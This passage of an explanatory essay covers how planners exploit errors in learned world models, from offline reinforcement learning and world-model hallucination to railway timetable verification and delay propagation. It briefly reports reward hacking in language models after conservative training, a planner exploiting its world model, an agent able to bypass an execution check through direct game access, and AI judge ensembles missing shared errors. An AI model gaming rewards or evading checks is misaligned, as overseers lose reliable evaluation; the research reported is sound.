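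Even fully separate models can share an omission. Suppose model j predicts y + c + eⱼ, where y is the true outcome, c is an error common to all the models and eⱼ is the model's own error. The average prediction is y + c + ē, so model j differs from the average by eⱼ − ē. The common error c cancels out of this difference, however large it is. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about groups of AI judges. Without an outside reference or some further assumption, their scores can't reveal an error that depends on the answer and affects every judge alike.

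If all three of the driver's maps predate the closure and show 18 minutes for the bridge, the penalty is zero whatever the value of λ.

### Planning for the worst model

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a decision problem, with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single model with a set M of plausible ones and looks for the policy that does best in its own worst case:

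max over π of min over m in M of J(π, m).

In offline learning, M contains models that agree with the recorded data wherever data exists. If the true model is in M, the policy can't do worse in reality than its lowest score across the models in M, but otherwise there is no such guarantee.

On the three maps that disagree, the worst time for the bridge is 24 minutes and the worst for the high street is 27, so a robust planner would still choose the bridge. If a fourth map shows the closure, the worst time for the bridge becomes 44 minutes, and the planner takes the high street, whatever the other three maps show. But a single mistaken report of a closure would also keep the driver off an open bridge.

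### Whether pessimism costs too much

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why an agent that can collect new data has good reason to be optimistic. High estimates for unfamiliar actions lead it to try them, and the results correct the estimates. An agent limited to a fixed set of recordings can't make these corrections, so an optimistic policy picks actions that the data barely cover. Pessimism prevents this, but it also rules out unfamiliar actions that would have worked well.

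Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use two slot machines to illustrate the drawback of penalizing uncertainty. The recorded data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, a policy plays the first machine forever. They instead train a policy on many models that make different predictions about the second machine, and give it a memory of what has happened so far. This policy tries the second machine briefly and then stays with the better one. The trial loses a little if the second machine is worse, but gains much more if it is better.

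They then tested this approach, without penalties, on 33 sets of recordings from simulated robots. On the main set of running tasks, it averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, the approach scored 28.8 against 64.9. It had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, but only three of those leads were statistically significant.

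They also added penalties to their own method and changed nothing else. The table gives the average scores, excluding the Adroit and AntMaze datasets where the method scored zero.

| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running tasks | 80.1 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL running tasks, narrower data | 64.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit, handling objects | 42.2 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
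| AntMaze | 43.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties lowered scores on average, though the comparison somewhat favours using no penalty (λ = 0) because Ni and colleagues had chosen the other settings to suit it. Penalties also produced large gains on some individual datasets. On one dataset for a one-legged hopper, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

How well the method without penalties performs seems to depend mainly on the quality of the recordings. It was among the best on 5 of 11 datasets of poor behaviour and 5 of 7 with decent behaviour and moderate variety, but on only 3 of 15 with decent behaviour and little variety. This makes sense, since a policy has less to gain and more to lose by departing from the recordings when the behaviour in them is good. Ni and colleagues tuned their method by its score in the true environment, as is usual on these benchmarks. A team with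 only recordings couldn't do that, which makes the results harder to apply in practice.

Caution during training may also fail to carry over to later stages. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that conservative offline training can increase reward hacking in language models once they continue to learn online. This is only indirect evidence about AI planners, because it concerns errors in the reward rather than in a world model.

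### Short rollouts and familiar plans

Ni and colleagues dropped the penalty but still end an imagined run, or rollout, when the models' disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recordings. The older practice, from a 2019 method, MBPO, is to start rollouts from recorded states and stop them after a few steps. This gives errors little time to compound, much as planning within the safe horizon does.

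A short rollout has a weakness of its own. The policy still needs to know how good the last imagined state is, and it gets this from a learned value estimate Q. For a rollout of H steps with a discount factor γ, the total is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value estimate Q at the end of a rollout has a weight of 95% after 5 steps and 8% after 250. If Q is too high for unfamiliar actions, a short rollout passes nearly all of that error on to the policy. Penalties normally hold Q down. Ni and colleagues tested stopping rollouts earlier without penalties, at the 90th percentile of recorded uncertainty instead of the maximum. The average score on the main running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the value estimates were far too high.

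With the looser limit, rollouts often ran for 64 to 512 steps, which required a better model as well as a better stopping rule. The team used 100 models instead of the usual handful; with only five, the average fell to 65.9. They also rescaled the numbers inside each network so that no single step could change the predicted state by more than a fixed amount. Without this, predictions in one test diverged after about ten steps.

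This result is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding that short horizons work better when data are scarce. Their planners shortened the horizon by giving later rewards little weight, whereas a short rollout still counts those rewards but estimates them with the value function Q.

Planners can also let rollouts finish and then discard the bad ones. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, flag an imagined state if the ensemble disagrees unusually strongly for that point in a rollout, and discard the rollout if too many of its states are flagged. In a driving simulator, their agent covered 502 metres per episode, compared with 391 for the standard method they built on. Its crash score was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449, but about the same per metre. The agent also earned a bonus for exploring uncertain places, so these figures don't isolate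 the effect of the filter.

A planner can also stay close to the data by penalizing unusual plans. Boney and colleagues did this with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from recorded sequences of states and actions. If the network changes a plan a lot, the plan is unlike anything in the recordings. This method can catch odd combinations of ordinary actions, which a limit on single actions misses. It helps less when the search has made the predicted states look ordinary, so Tian and colleagues compare the actions with the predicted states in their round-trip check.

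*Dream-MPC* suggests that limiting the search reduces exploitation in some systems, but the search during training also matters. RP1, the planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, evaluates 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the cross-entropy method. It still exploited the world model because it had learned to improve plans by practising against that same model.

A plan can be wrong even when the planner's data covers it well. If a bridge has closed but the trip records contain hundreds of crossings from before the closure, the bridge is still the best-documented route in town.

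### Varying the simulator

Domain randomization draws new parameter values θ, such as friction and mass, at the start of each training episode and trains the policy π to maximize the average of J(π, θ) over the draws. This protects against a misjudged friction value as long as the real value lies in or near the sampled range.

Consider again the cart from *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, with a small reward on the left and a larger one behind a wall on the right. Suppose an engineer varies the drag and the weight of the cart but forgets the wall, and going right is better in every version:

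J(right, θ) > J(left, θ) for every θ.

Going right then also has the higher average and the higher worst case, so neither domain randomization nor a robust objective over these versions will make the planner send the cart left, however many versions there are.

The engineer could add the wall to some of the versions, but adding it to only a few may not be enough. With a wall in a tenth of them, always going right still earns about 2.7 times as much on average as always going left, because the reward on the right is about three times as large. A robust objective would send the cart left. A policy with memory could learn to go right and turn back if the cart stopped, provided the episode left enough time. All of these approaches require someone to have anticipated the wall.

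Real recordings can help separate a wrong parameter from a missing rule. *EMPIRIC* (2026), a robot planning system, provides tools that fit a simulator's parameters to recordings, replay the recordings and locate the remaining errors. Its instructions explicitly call for distinguishing between the two problems. If no amount of drag can explain why the cart stopped at position 8, the simulator needs new code. But the tools need a recording in which the cart hits the wall.

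AI systems have been worse at allowing for missing rules than for other faults. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tested how well AI agents that run experiments estimate their own uncertainty. Current models coped with weak data and with simulators whose calculations were too coarse. When the simulator lacked some of the real physics, only two of the models tested, Astra and Fable 5.2, gave ranges that contained the true answer about as often as they should. This shows that an agent can allow for missing physics, at least when it can compare its simulator with experiments.

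### Retraining on failures

A more direct approach is to correct the model. LeWM, one of two world models that RP1 used to move a cube, treated missed grasps as successful. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* describes a repair that follows an old scheme called Dyna. The researchers ran the planner in the simulated environment and trained the world model further on the results, including the failures. Then they retrained the planner on the corrected model.

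With LeWM, the success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0%, and the false grasps became much rarer. With a second world model, PLDM, the success rate rose from 85.3% to 93.3%. A robot that does nothing succeeds on 56% of these tasks, so the paper also reports the share of the remaining 44 percentage points that a planner gains. That share rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with LeWM and from 66.6% to 84.8% with PLDM.

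The researchers ran two rounds of the repair and kept the one that did better in validation. They note that the repair reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, and that nobody yet knows when exploitation will return. A retrained planner searches a new model with new errors, so one round can't rule out further exploitation.

This kind of repair finds errors that an ensemble would miss, because the planner's choices lead directly to them. Acceptance tests that include the planner's own runs have the same advantage. However, the robot has to fail first, which does little harm in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a road. For world models written as code, the failures may not be enough to repair the model, since the language models in Aguilar Martín's experiments often couldn't infer a missing rule from examples.

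### Asking which prediction looks real

People can often spot an impossible prediction without knowing how to do the task. *RENEW*, by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, uses this ability to repair a world model without new recordings. The model imagines two short sequences, and a judge picks the more realistic one. The question has to be about realism, because a judge asked which sequence did the task better might choose one that took a shortcut through a wall.

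Let ℓ(σ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a sequence σ, given its starting state and actions. The method treats the chance that a judge prefers σ₀ to σ₁ as

1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ(σ₀) − ℓ(σ₁))),

and adjusts the model to make the judge's actual choices as likely as possible. Sequences that the judge finds realistic thereby become more probable in the model. To save on questions, *RENEW* starts most of the sequences where an ensemble disagrees.

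With 1,600 answers, targeted questions raised the accuracy of models of a 10×10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, while questions that started from random places raised it to 93.2%. In a 20×20 maze, accuracy rose from 87.9% to 94.9% with targeted questions and to 93.2% with random ones, a difference within the margin of error. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, targeted questions improved the model, but random ones made it worse than before.

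These answers came from a program that knew the true rules, not from people, who would make mistakes. The researchers measured prediction accuracy rather than plan quality. Comparisons are also a slow way to teach a model from scratch, since it took about a million of them to match a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

*RENEW* could miss omissions for two reasons. First, if all the models in the ensemble share an error, few questions will be about it. Second, some errors look realistic. Anyone can see that a car shouldn't drive through a wall, but a car crossing a closed bridge looks normal to a judge who doesn't know the bridge is closed.

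### Collecting data where the model fails

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, attribute convincing but false predictions to gaps in the training data. They trained a video world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds of hallucination. The model might redraw an unfamiliar maze with walls from a maze it was trained on. It might predict much the same future whatever the agent did. Or it might predict an impossible event, such as a ball jumping back into play after a goal in Pong.

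Three warning signs of poor predictions need no labels. The first turns the predicted state into an image, encodes that image back into a state and measures how much the state has changed. The second measures how much a prediction shifts while the model is still refining it, and the third compares predictions made from different random seeds. On about 9,000 recorded sequences that the model hadn't trained on, the rank correlation between each sign and prediction quality had an absolute value of about 0.80.

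That is a strong result, but it applies to ordinary sequences, and a planner doesn't choose those. Tian and colleagues found that scores based on a model's predictions could barely identify bad plans once a search had optimized those predictions. The two studies used different models and scores, and nobody seems to have tested these three signs on plans from a long search.

Hansen and Wang also used the signs to choose new data. They collected 50 runs on each of ten tasks that the model had never seen, steering towards situations where the first sign was high. They then trained the model further and planned with it, and the average score rose from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. Runs by experts or by people playing freely raised it to 0.362, and a mixture of all the sources raised it to 0.390. Random runs lowered it to 0.228. These scores come from only three episodes per task, so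 the smaller differences may be noise. They do suggest that the choice of data matters and that "preventable" in the paper's title is optimistic.

Another change, which required no new recordings, was to draw training examples equally from every task. Previously, the 20 tasks with the most video had supplied 26% of the frames, and the 20 with the least had supplied only 0.7%. Equal sampling made predictions somewhat more accurate and more responsive to actions.

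### Checking while the plan runs

Some systems check for errors during planning or execution. *MEND* (2026) flags the parts of a predicted scene that look wrong, then either makes them more plausible or saves them for retraining. Checking plausibility has limits, though, because the false predictions in the Wall task looked as ordinary as true ones.

Comparing predictions with actual outcomes doesn't have this limitation. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an AI agent writes a program that simulates a puzzle game and plans with it. A separate program carries out the plan one move at a time, stops at the first frame that differs from the prediction and records the difference. Each plan therefore also tests the model in the situations that the planner seeks out. The agent can still bypass this check because it also has direct access to the game.

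Stopping at the first mismatch between prediction and outcome is enough in a puzzle game, where a wrong move does little harm, but a robot may already have dropped the cube by then. The safeguard also works only if the system notices the mismatch. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and drove on, dragging the person.

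## How railway planners check a simplified timetable in detail

Railway planners can find many of their mistakes before any train runs, whereas a robot that compares its predictions with outcomes has to act first. The planners can do this because they have a second, more detailed model of the railway. They search for a good timetable in the simple model, test it in the detailed one, and use any conflicts to correct the simple model's constraints.

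### Two models of the same railway

The simple model, called macroscopic, treats stations and junctions as points and gives each train a minimum running time between them. Unlike the basic timetable model, it also requires a minimum time, called the headway, between two trains on the same track. The detailed, or microscopic, model contains the signals, switches, gradients and speed limits, and calculates how each train accelerates and brakes. In *A three-level framework for performance-based railway timetabling*, Goverde, Besinovic and colleagues search in the macroscopic model because its speed lets them compare many candidate timetables.

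The macroscopic model mainly leaves out signalling. A railway divides its track into blocks and lets only one train at a time into each. A train must have its block reserved before it gets there, because the driver must see a clear signal while there is still room to brake. The blocking time is the period when no other train may use the block. It covers setting the route, the driver's reaction, the approach over at least the braking distance, the run through the block, the rest of the train clearing it, and the release of the route.

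Suppose the macroscopic model requires a headway of 3 minutes, and two identical trains leave a station at 8:00 and 8:03. They run at the same speed, so they stay 3 minutes apart. Further on, the 8:00 train enters a long block at 8:05:00 and has cleared and released it by 8:07:50. The 8:03 train enters at 8:08:00, so the two are never in the block together. But the 8:03 train needs the block from 8:07:00, a minute before it arrives. For 50 seconds both trains need the block, so the driver of the 8:03 gets a warning signal and has to brake.

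The headway that two trains really need is

h = max (e − s) over all the blocks they share.

Here e is the time from the leading train's departure until it releases the block, and s is the time from the following train's departure until it needs the block. In the example, e is 7 minutes 50 seconds and s is 4 minutes, so the trains must depart at least 3 minutes 50 seconds apart. A default headway of 5 minutes would have prevented this conflict, but it would waste track capacity whenever two trains could safely run closer together.

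A simplified timetable can also hide conflicts at stations. Two trains going to different platforms may need the same switches in the station throat, where the tracks fan out, but a model that treats the station as a single point leaves those switches out. Running times can also be unrealistic. Goverde and colleagues point out that a lot of spare time on a short stretch would force a train to crawl, and that German practice rules out cruising speeds below 40 km/h. Rounding a running time down to a whole minute can make it too short for any train to achieve.

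### The micro–macro loop

Bešinović, Goverde and colleagues (2016), in *An integrated micro–macro approach to robust railway timetabling*, connect the two models in a loop. The paper is also a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Integrated capacity assessment and timetabling models for dense railway networks* (Bešinović, 2017). The method works as follows:

1. Calculate each train's fastest possible run from its mass, pulling power and braking rate and from the track's gradients and speed limits. Add at least 5% of spare time.
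2. Calculate the blocking times, and from them the headway for every pair of trains that meet at a main point.
3. Build the macroscopic network, keeping only the points where train routes start, end, join, split or cross.
4. Search for a good timetable on that network.
5. Convert the timetable back to the detailed model by working out how fast each train would have to run to keep to it.
6. Recalculate the blocking times and look for overlaps.
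7. If two trains overlap, lengthen the headway between them and return to step 4.

The search in step 4 takes the train lines in random order. It gives each line the slot with the lowest penalty score that fits around the lines already placed, and cancels the line if nothing fits. It does this 1,000 times and keeps the best timetable. The score includes extra running and stopping time, missed connections and cancelled trains, plus a penalty based on simulated random delays.

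Step 5 is needed because the macroscopic timetable gives times only at the main points. The method spreads a train's spare time over the stretches in between, in proportion to their running times. It then searches for the cruising speed that uses up exactly that spare time by repeatedly halving the range of possible speeds. The lowest speed it allows is 30% of the speed limit, or 39 km/h on a 130 km/h line.

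Step 7 adds the largest overlap between two trains on a stretch of line, c, to the headway between them, h, so that the headway becomes h + c at the nearer of the two main points. Bešinović gives a real example from the approach to Utrecht, where a local train and an intercity had a headway of 150 seconds. They overlapped in three places, by 48, 38 and 38 seconds, so the new headway was 198 seconds. The optimizer receives only this number and no information about the blocks. In the next round it may move either train or reverse their order.

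A timetable without conflicts then has to pass a capacity test. The method pushes the trains together until they are as close as the signals allow, and measures what share of the hour they take up. For lines with mixed traffic, the International Union of Railways recommends keeping this share, called the infrastructure occupation, to at most 75% at peak times and 60% over the whole day. If a line is too full, the method searches again, this time allowing fast trains to run more slowly and giving slow trains less spare time, because trains with similar speeds fit closer together.

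This check examines the timetable that the optimizer chose, unlike an acceptance test on random runs. If the optimizer exploits a headway that is too short, the timetable being checked contains the resulting conflict.

### Results on the Dutch network

Bešinović and colleagues tried the method on the lines connecting Utrecht, Eindhoven, Tilburg and Nijmegen, with 20 train lines running twice an hour. The detailed model had 950 block sections and 28 timetable points, such as stations and junctions. The macroscopic model kept 15 of those points. The loop produced a timetable without conflicts after nine rounds and about 20 minutes of computing. The busiest line had an occupation of 54.7%.

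A related study in the thesis gives the number of conflicts in each round, for the 80 km line between Utrecht and Eindhoven.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of trains in conflict | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total overlap (seconds) | 160 | 130 | 98 | 110 | 65 | 8 | 0 |

Conflicts increased in round 4 because solving one conflict can create others. The same thing happened on the larger network in rounds where the new headways made the optimizer reorder the trains.

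The team also tested 17 other line plans, each with 16 to 25 lines. These took 3 to 15 rounds and 6 to 31 minutes. Busier plans generally needed more rounds, but the mix of trains also mattered. One plan with 21 lines took 5 rounds, while another with 21 lines took 11.

### Nothing guarantees a usable result

The loop ended successfully on every line plan that Bešinović and colleagues report, but they don't prove that it always will. Each correction lengthens a headway. If later rounds keep the longer headways, this part of the loop would have to stop eventually, because once the headways between two trains no longer fit into the hour, the optimizer has to cancel one of them. That ends the conflict, but the railway loses a train it wanted to run.

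The capacity test lacks even this guarantee. It allows fast trains to run more slowly, but the optimizer penalizes extra running time and may not slow them. If the request contains too many trains for the track, a planner has to change the request.

The final timetable may also not be the best one. The search is random, and a headway that was right for one draft may be longer than needed in the next, where the trains run at different speeds. Exact methods avoid this problem because, if they run to the end, they find the best timetable in their model or show that none exists. *An exact decomposition approach for the real-time Train Dispatching problem* (Lamorgese and Mannino) splits the rescheduling of delayed trains into a main problem for the line and subproblems for the stations. *An exact micro–macro approach to cyclic and non-cyclic train timetabling* (Lamorgese, Mannino and Natvig, 2017)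 applies an exact method to timetables.

### Checking a timetable already in use

The framework of Goverde and colleagues adds a third level to the loop. Once the timetable has passed the detailed checks, this level sets energy-saving speeds between the main stations and adjusts the times of local trains at minor stops, as far as neighbouring trains allow. On nearly the same Dutch network, the energy-saving speeds cut calculated energy use by 35% compared with driving as fast as possible. Cruising more slowly saved only 8.7% on its own, so most of the saving came from letting trains coast.

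A later version of the study, which the thesis reprints, compares the new timetable with the one from 2011.

| | 2011 timetable | Optimized timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Running times too short for the train | 9 | 0 |
| Track conflicts | 1 | 0 |
| Highest occupation of a line | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| Average journey time above the minimum | 18.3% | 9.1% |

The 2011 timetable had more spare time overall, but much of it was just before the main stations. Nine other runs were too short by a total of 291 seconds, so those trains would have been late even on a day without disturbances.

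The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because the loop changed the new timetable until the microscopic model showed no conflicts, and the researchers then used the same model to compare the two timetables. Bastani and colleagues criticized this practice in other fields. The shorter journey times are more informative, because the loop did not require them to be shorter than in 2011. Still, only running the trains could show whether the new timetable works as well as the model predicts.

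### Adding some of the detail to the simple model

Another approach is to put the most important details into the macroscopic model from the start. In *A New Method for Inserting Train Paths into a Timetable*, Dekker, Häll and colleagues (2024) do this to find room for one more train in an existing timetable, a common task in Sweden. Their macroscopic model also lists the routes between each station track and the line outside, and records which routes conflict. They expect this to catch most of the conflicts that a microscopic model would show.

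For each station track, stretch of line and connecting route, the method calculates when the new train could use it. It then works along the line from the origin. For each time the train could reach a place, it records the latest departure that would get it there. At the destination, it lists every option except those where another option leaves later and arrives no later, or arrives earlier and leaves no earlier. On a 180 km line from Gothenburg to the Norwegian border, it found eight options for a freight train within a seven-hour window. This took 0.3 seconds, not counting preparation.

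Extra headway covers some of the missing detail. The Swedish rail administration requires at least one minute between one train's use of a block and the next, and Dekker and colleagues generally keep trains three minutes apart. This margin isn't always enough, since the trains in the example with the long block were also three minutes apart. The model also treats each single-track stretch as one block, which is cautious because a real stretch may have room for two trains following each other. It optimistically assumes that trains can enter any station from both directions at once, so where a station forbids this, the model has a relaxed constraint.

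### The detailed model is a model too

A microscopic model also contains simplifications. The one in the thesis gives each train a single braking rate and usually assumes that drivers react within 1.5 to 2 seconds. In another chapter, Bešinović calibrates the equations of train motion with measurements from the line between Rotterdam and Delft. The Dutch case study also included only some of the freight trains. A timetable that passes the check is free of conflicts if trains behave as the model assumes.

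Larger errors can arise when software builds the detailed model automatically. *GROSS* (Penell and Dailisan, 2026) describes an open simulation of the German railways that combines OpenStreetMap track data with published timetables and runs in SUMO, a traffic simulator used mostly for roads. Penell and Dailisan found that naively converting the track layout can cause deadlocks, in which trains block each other permanently. For instance, where there are two parallel tracks, the standard tools may send trains in both directions along the same one.

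When a vehicle has been stuck for too long, SUMO "teleports" it past the blockage. This distorts road results only slightly, but on a railway it lets a train move in ways the track would not allow. With the standard tools, the simulation of Germany had about one teleport per train, even though a blocked train normally had to wait 30 minutes first. GROSS matches trains to tracks and platforms more carefully, which reduced the rate to 0.22 teleports per train. The rate fell from 0.92 to 0.01 in North Rhine-Westphalia, but only from 1.02 to 0.58 in Bavaria.

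Teleporting lets a train pass through another if it waits long enough, so the simulator delays this impossible move but doesn't prevent it. An optimizer that used this simulator to score timetables might choose one that runs two trains head-on along a single track, despite the wait. GROSS also makes some trains jump by design. It can remove a train at one stop and put it back at the next if a stop is missing from the map data or the timetable would require an impossible speed. Repairs of various kinds affected 18% of trips.

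The simulation also has errors that make a timetable look worse than it is. With the standard tools, the median delay was between 42 and 88 minutes, depending on the region. GROSS reduced this to between 2.5 and 10 minutes, but it still produces more long delays than Deutsche Bahn, the national operator, records. Penell and Dailisan link many of these delays to missing operating rules. The simulated trains can't switch to another platform when theirs is occupied. Two trains can also enter a single-track section from opposite ends and get stuck, whereas a real dispatcher would hold one back.

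## How delays spread, and what happened when new timetables entered service

Trains can still run late under a timetable that passes the track-level check, because doors jam and drivers lose time. Planners therefore also need to know how far a delay will spread, which they can calculate from one simple rule.

### How one late train delays another

A train can't leave before its planned time, and it can't leave before the events it depends on have happened. If event j has to follow event i by at least t_ij minutes, and π_j is the planned time of j, then its actual time is

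x_j = max(π_j, x_i + t_ij).

If j depends on several events, the one that holds it up longest determines x_j.

Suppose a train due at 10:00 arrives 6 minutes late. Passengers need 3 minutes to change to a train that should leave at 10:05, so they reach it at 10:09 and it leaves 4 minutes late. The timetable allowed 5 minutes for the change, and those 2 minutes of buffer cut the delay from 6 minutes to 4. If the next leg has 1 minute of buffer, the connecting train reaches its next station 3 minutes late. Each link passes on the delay minus the buffer, or nothing if the buffer is larger.

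The rule assumes that the connecting train waits. A dispatcher could send it at 10:05, which would stop the delay from spreading but leave the passengers behind. The dispatcher has less choice when two trains share a track, because the one behind can't pass.

Delays spread fastest where trains run close together. The passenger association citrap-vaud (2023) published slides from Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) about Lausanne, where at some hours four trains left for Geneva within 8 minutes. The first was the IC1, a long-distance train that was on time only 87.1% of the time in western Switzerland in 2022, and its delays held up the other three. Suppose four trains are scheduled to leave at 8:00, 8:03, 8:05 and 8:08 and must stay at least 2 minutes apart. If the first leaves 4 minutes late, the others leave at 8:06, 8:08 and 8:10, which is 3, 3 and 2 minutes late, for a total delay of 12 minutes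 across the four trains.

### Where an optimizer puts spare time

An optimizer that minimizes planned travel time removes buffer unless another constraint prevents it. In an hourly timetable, the repetition can be such a constraint. Suppose a single train shuttles between two towns and leaves the first one every hour on the hour. Each direction takes at least 25 minutes, and the train needs at least 4 minutes to turn round at each end, for a total of 58 minutes. The timetable therefore has to contain 2 spare minutes. If the optimizer weights time by the number of passengers, it will put both minutes at a terminus, where the train is empty. There they help the next trip start on time, but they don't reduce the delay for passengers who are already late.

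Kroon, Dekker and colleagues (2006) point out in *Stochastic Improvement of Cyclic Railway Timetables* that more buffer time isn't always better. On a day without disturbances, a train with spare time still has to wait for its planned departure. Longer scheduled trips can also require more trains and staff.

### When a delay never dies out

If the shuttle leaves 10 minutes late, it makes up 2 minutes on every round trip, so its next departures are 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 minutes late. But if repair work slows the train by 1.5 minutes in each direction, the round trip takes at least 61 minutes. The timetable is then unstable, because the train loses another minute every hour. After 16 hours it is 16 minutes late, even if nothing else has gone wrong.

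On a real network, the loops are harder to see. A train may wait for a connecting train, which waits for a free track, which depends on a train that left an hour earlier. *Railway timetable stability analysis using max-plus system theory* (Goverde, 2007) describes a way to test all the loops at once. It uses max-plus algebra, which replaces addition with taking the maximum, and multiplication with addition. The propagation rule contains only maximums and additions, so it becomes a linear equation in this algebra. Mathematicians can then use versions of standard tools for linear systems, including eigenvalues.

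The eigenvalue that matters here is

λ = max over all loops of (minimum time around the loop) / (number of periods the loop spans).

λ is the shortest period at which the whole network could repeat its timetable. If λ is less than the actual period T, every delay eventually dies out. If λ equals T, some delays can persist forever, and if λ is greater than T, they grow. Sparing and Goverde (2017) likewise define stability by the shortest period that the constraints allow. For the shuttle, λ is 58 minutes before the repair work and 61 during it. With a second train on the line, each train would leave the first town every two hours, so the loop would span two periods and λ would fall to 30.5 minutes.

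According to the abstract of Goverde's doctoral thesis, *Punctuality of railway operations and timetable stability analysis*, the method also identifies the critical processes and calculates how long the network takes to recover. A stable timetable can still be a poor one if delays take too long to clear. Before the repair work, the shuttle's timetable was stable but needed five hours to recover from a 10-minute delay.

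The test is weak if the planner uses the same minimum times to check feasibility and to test stability. A feasible timetable allows at least the minimum time for every activity, so the minimum times around any loop can't add up to more than the timetable provides, and λ can't exceed T. To find a truly unstable timetable, the planner needs more accurate times or a dependency that the original model left out.

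### Simulating many days

Planners use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how late trains will be on an average day, which the stability test doesn't show. They try the timetable on many randomly generated days. For each day, the computer draws a disturbance for every run and stop, adds it to the minimum duration, and applies the propagation rule to each event in turn. The average delay over all the days is a measure of how robust the timetable is.

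Halving the random error in that average requires simulating four times as many days. Rare events are a bigger problem. If a certain kind of breakdown happens on 1% of days, the chance that it appears in none of 20 simulated days is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The same formula gives the chance that random tests miss a rare rule in a game.

Simulation only scores a finished timetable, so planners used to change the timetable, simulate it and change it again. Kroon and colleagues put the simulation inside the optimizer, which could then search for the timetable with the lowest average delay.

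### Moving buffer without adding any

A small example in their paper shows why the position of the buffer matters. A train makes two trips in a row. Each has a random disturbance that averages 1 minute and follows an exponential distribution, so small disturbances are common and large ones rare. The planner has 1 minute of buffer to divide between the trips. If s₁ goes to the first trip and s₂ to the second, their formulas give an expected total delay at the two arrivals of

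e^(−s₁) + e^(−s₂) + (1 + s₂)e^(−(s₁ + s₂)).

Splitting the buffer evenly gives 1.77 minutes. The best split puts 0.80 minutes on the first trip and 0.20 on the second, which gives 1.71. A delay on the first trip can make the train late at both stations, so preventing it matters more. But buffer on the second trip can absorb delay from either trip, so the planner should keep some there.

A 3% gain is small, but there are many more ways to move buffer around in a network. Kroon and colleagues tried their method on the planned 2007 timetable for the area north of Amsterdam, with about 50 passenger trains an hour, stretches of single track and bridges that open for ships. They estimated the size of the disturbances from records of train movements in February 2006. To avoid counting knock-on delays as new disturbances, they used only movements that no other train had held up.

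The optimizer then chose one timetable to minimize the average weighted delay over 20 simulated days of 21 hours each. It could move buffer between activities, but the total running-time buffer was limited and the trains had to stay in their original order. In one version, no running time could change by more than a minute.

| | Original timetable | Changes of up to 1 minute | No limit on changes |
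|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay (minutes) | 1.22 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| On time, all stations | 85.5% | 90.2% | 90.9% |
| On time, official measuring points | 86.7% | 92.4% | 93.4% |

"On time" here means less than 3 minutes late. Nearly all the improvement came from small changes. Punctuality rose more at the official measuring points partly because the optimizer weighted delays there more heavily.

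The optimizer's curse applies to these results as well, because a timetable tuned to 20 particular days will tend to look too good on those days. Kroon and colleagues also compared the timetables on newly drawn disturbances, with averages up to 30% smaller or larger. On the optimizer's penalty score, which combines several kinds of delay, the timetable with changes of up to a minute did 29% better than the original when disturbances were 10% smaller and 24% better when they were 10% larger. The advantage was 27% in the original test, so little of it can have come from luck with the sample. But every test assumed independent, exponentially distributed disturbances, so none covered bad weather that slows every train at once.

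The model also leaves out dispatchers, so trains in the simulated days always keep their order and connections always wait. Kroon and colleagues explain that they couldn't let the optimizer make these decisions too, because it is given every disturbance of each simulated day in advance and would dispatch trains using information that no real dispatcher has. This would be another case of model exploitation, since the model would lack the constraint that future disturbances are unknown. The researchers consider the omission acceptable for small disturbances, which rarely require a dispatcher to step in.

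### Eight weeks on the Zaanlijn

In the summer of 2006, the Dutch operator NS tried the method with real trains on the Zaanlijn, the line between Den Helder and Amsterdam, which had been less punctual than the rest of the network for years. The new timetable kept the same total running-time buffer and stopping times, so passengers' planned journeys hardly changed.

| | Zaanlijn | All of the Netherlands |
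|---|---|---|
| First 13 weeks of 2006 | 79.4% | 86.5% |
| Eight-week trial | 85.4% | 84.8% |

The line went from 7.1 percentage points below the national average to 0.6 above it, a large change for a timetable with no extra buffer. The improvement is close to that in the simulations, although those covered a larger area and a different year's timetable.

Kroon and colleagues are cautious about the result because the trial was short. They also suggest that staff may have performed better because they knew a trial was under way. The comparison sets winter and early spring against summer, and the Zaanlijn may respond to the seasons differently from other lines. Chance alone is a less likely explanation, since the line had been below average for several years.

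The new timetable helped mainly on days with small disturbances and had no clear advantage during major disruptions. In the worst week, punctuality fell to 74.8% on the Zaanlijn and 75.4% nationally. A well-placed minute of buffer can absorb a slow departure but makes little difference when a line is blocked.

### Great Britain, May 2018

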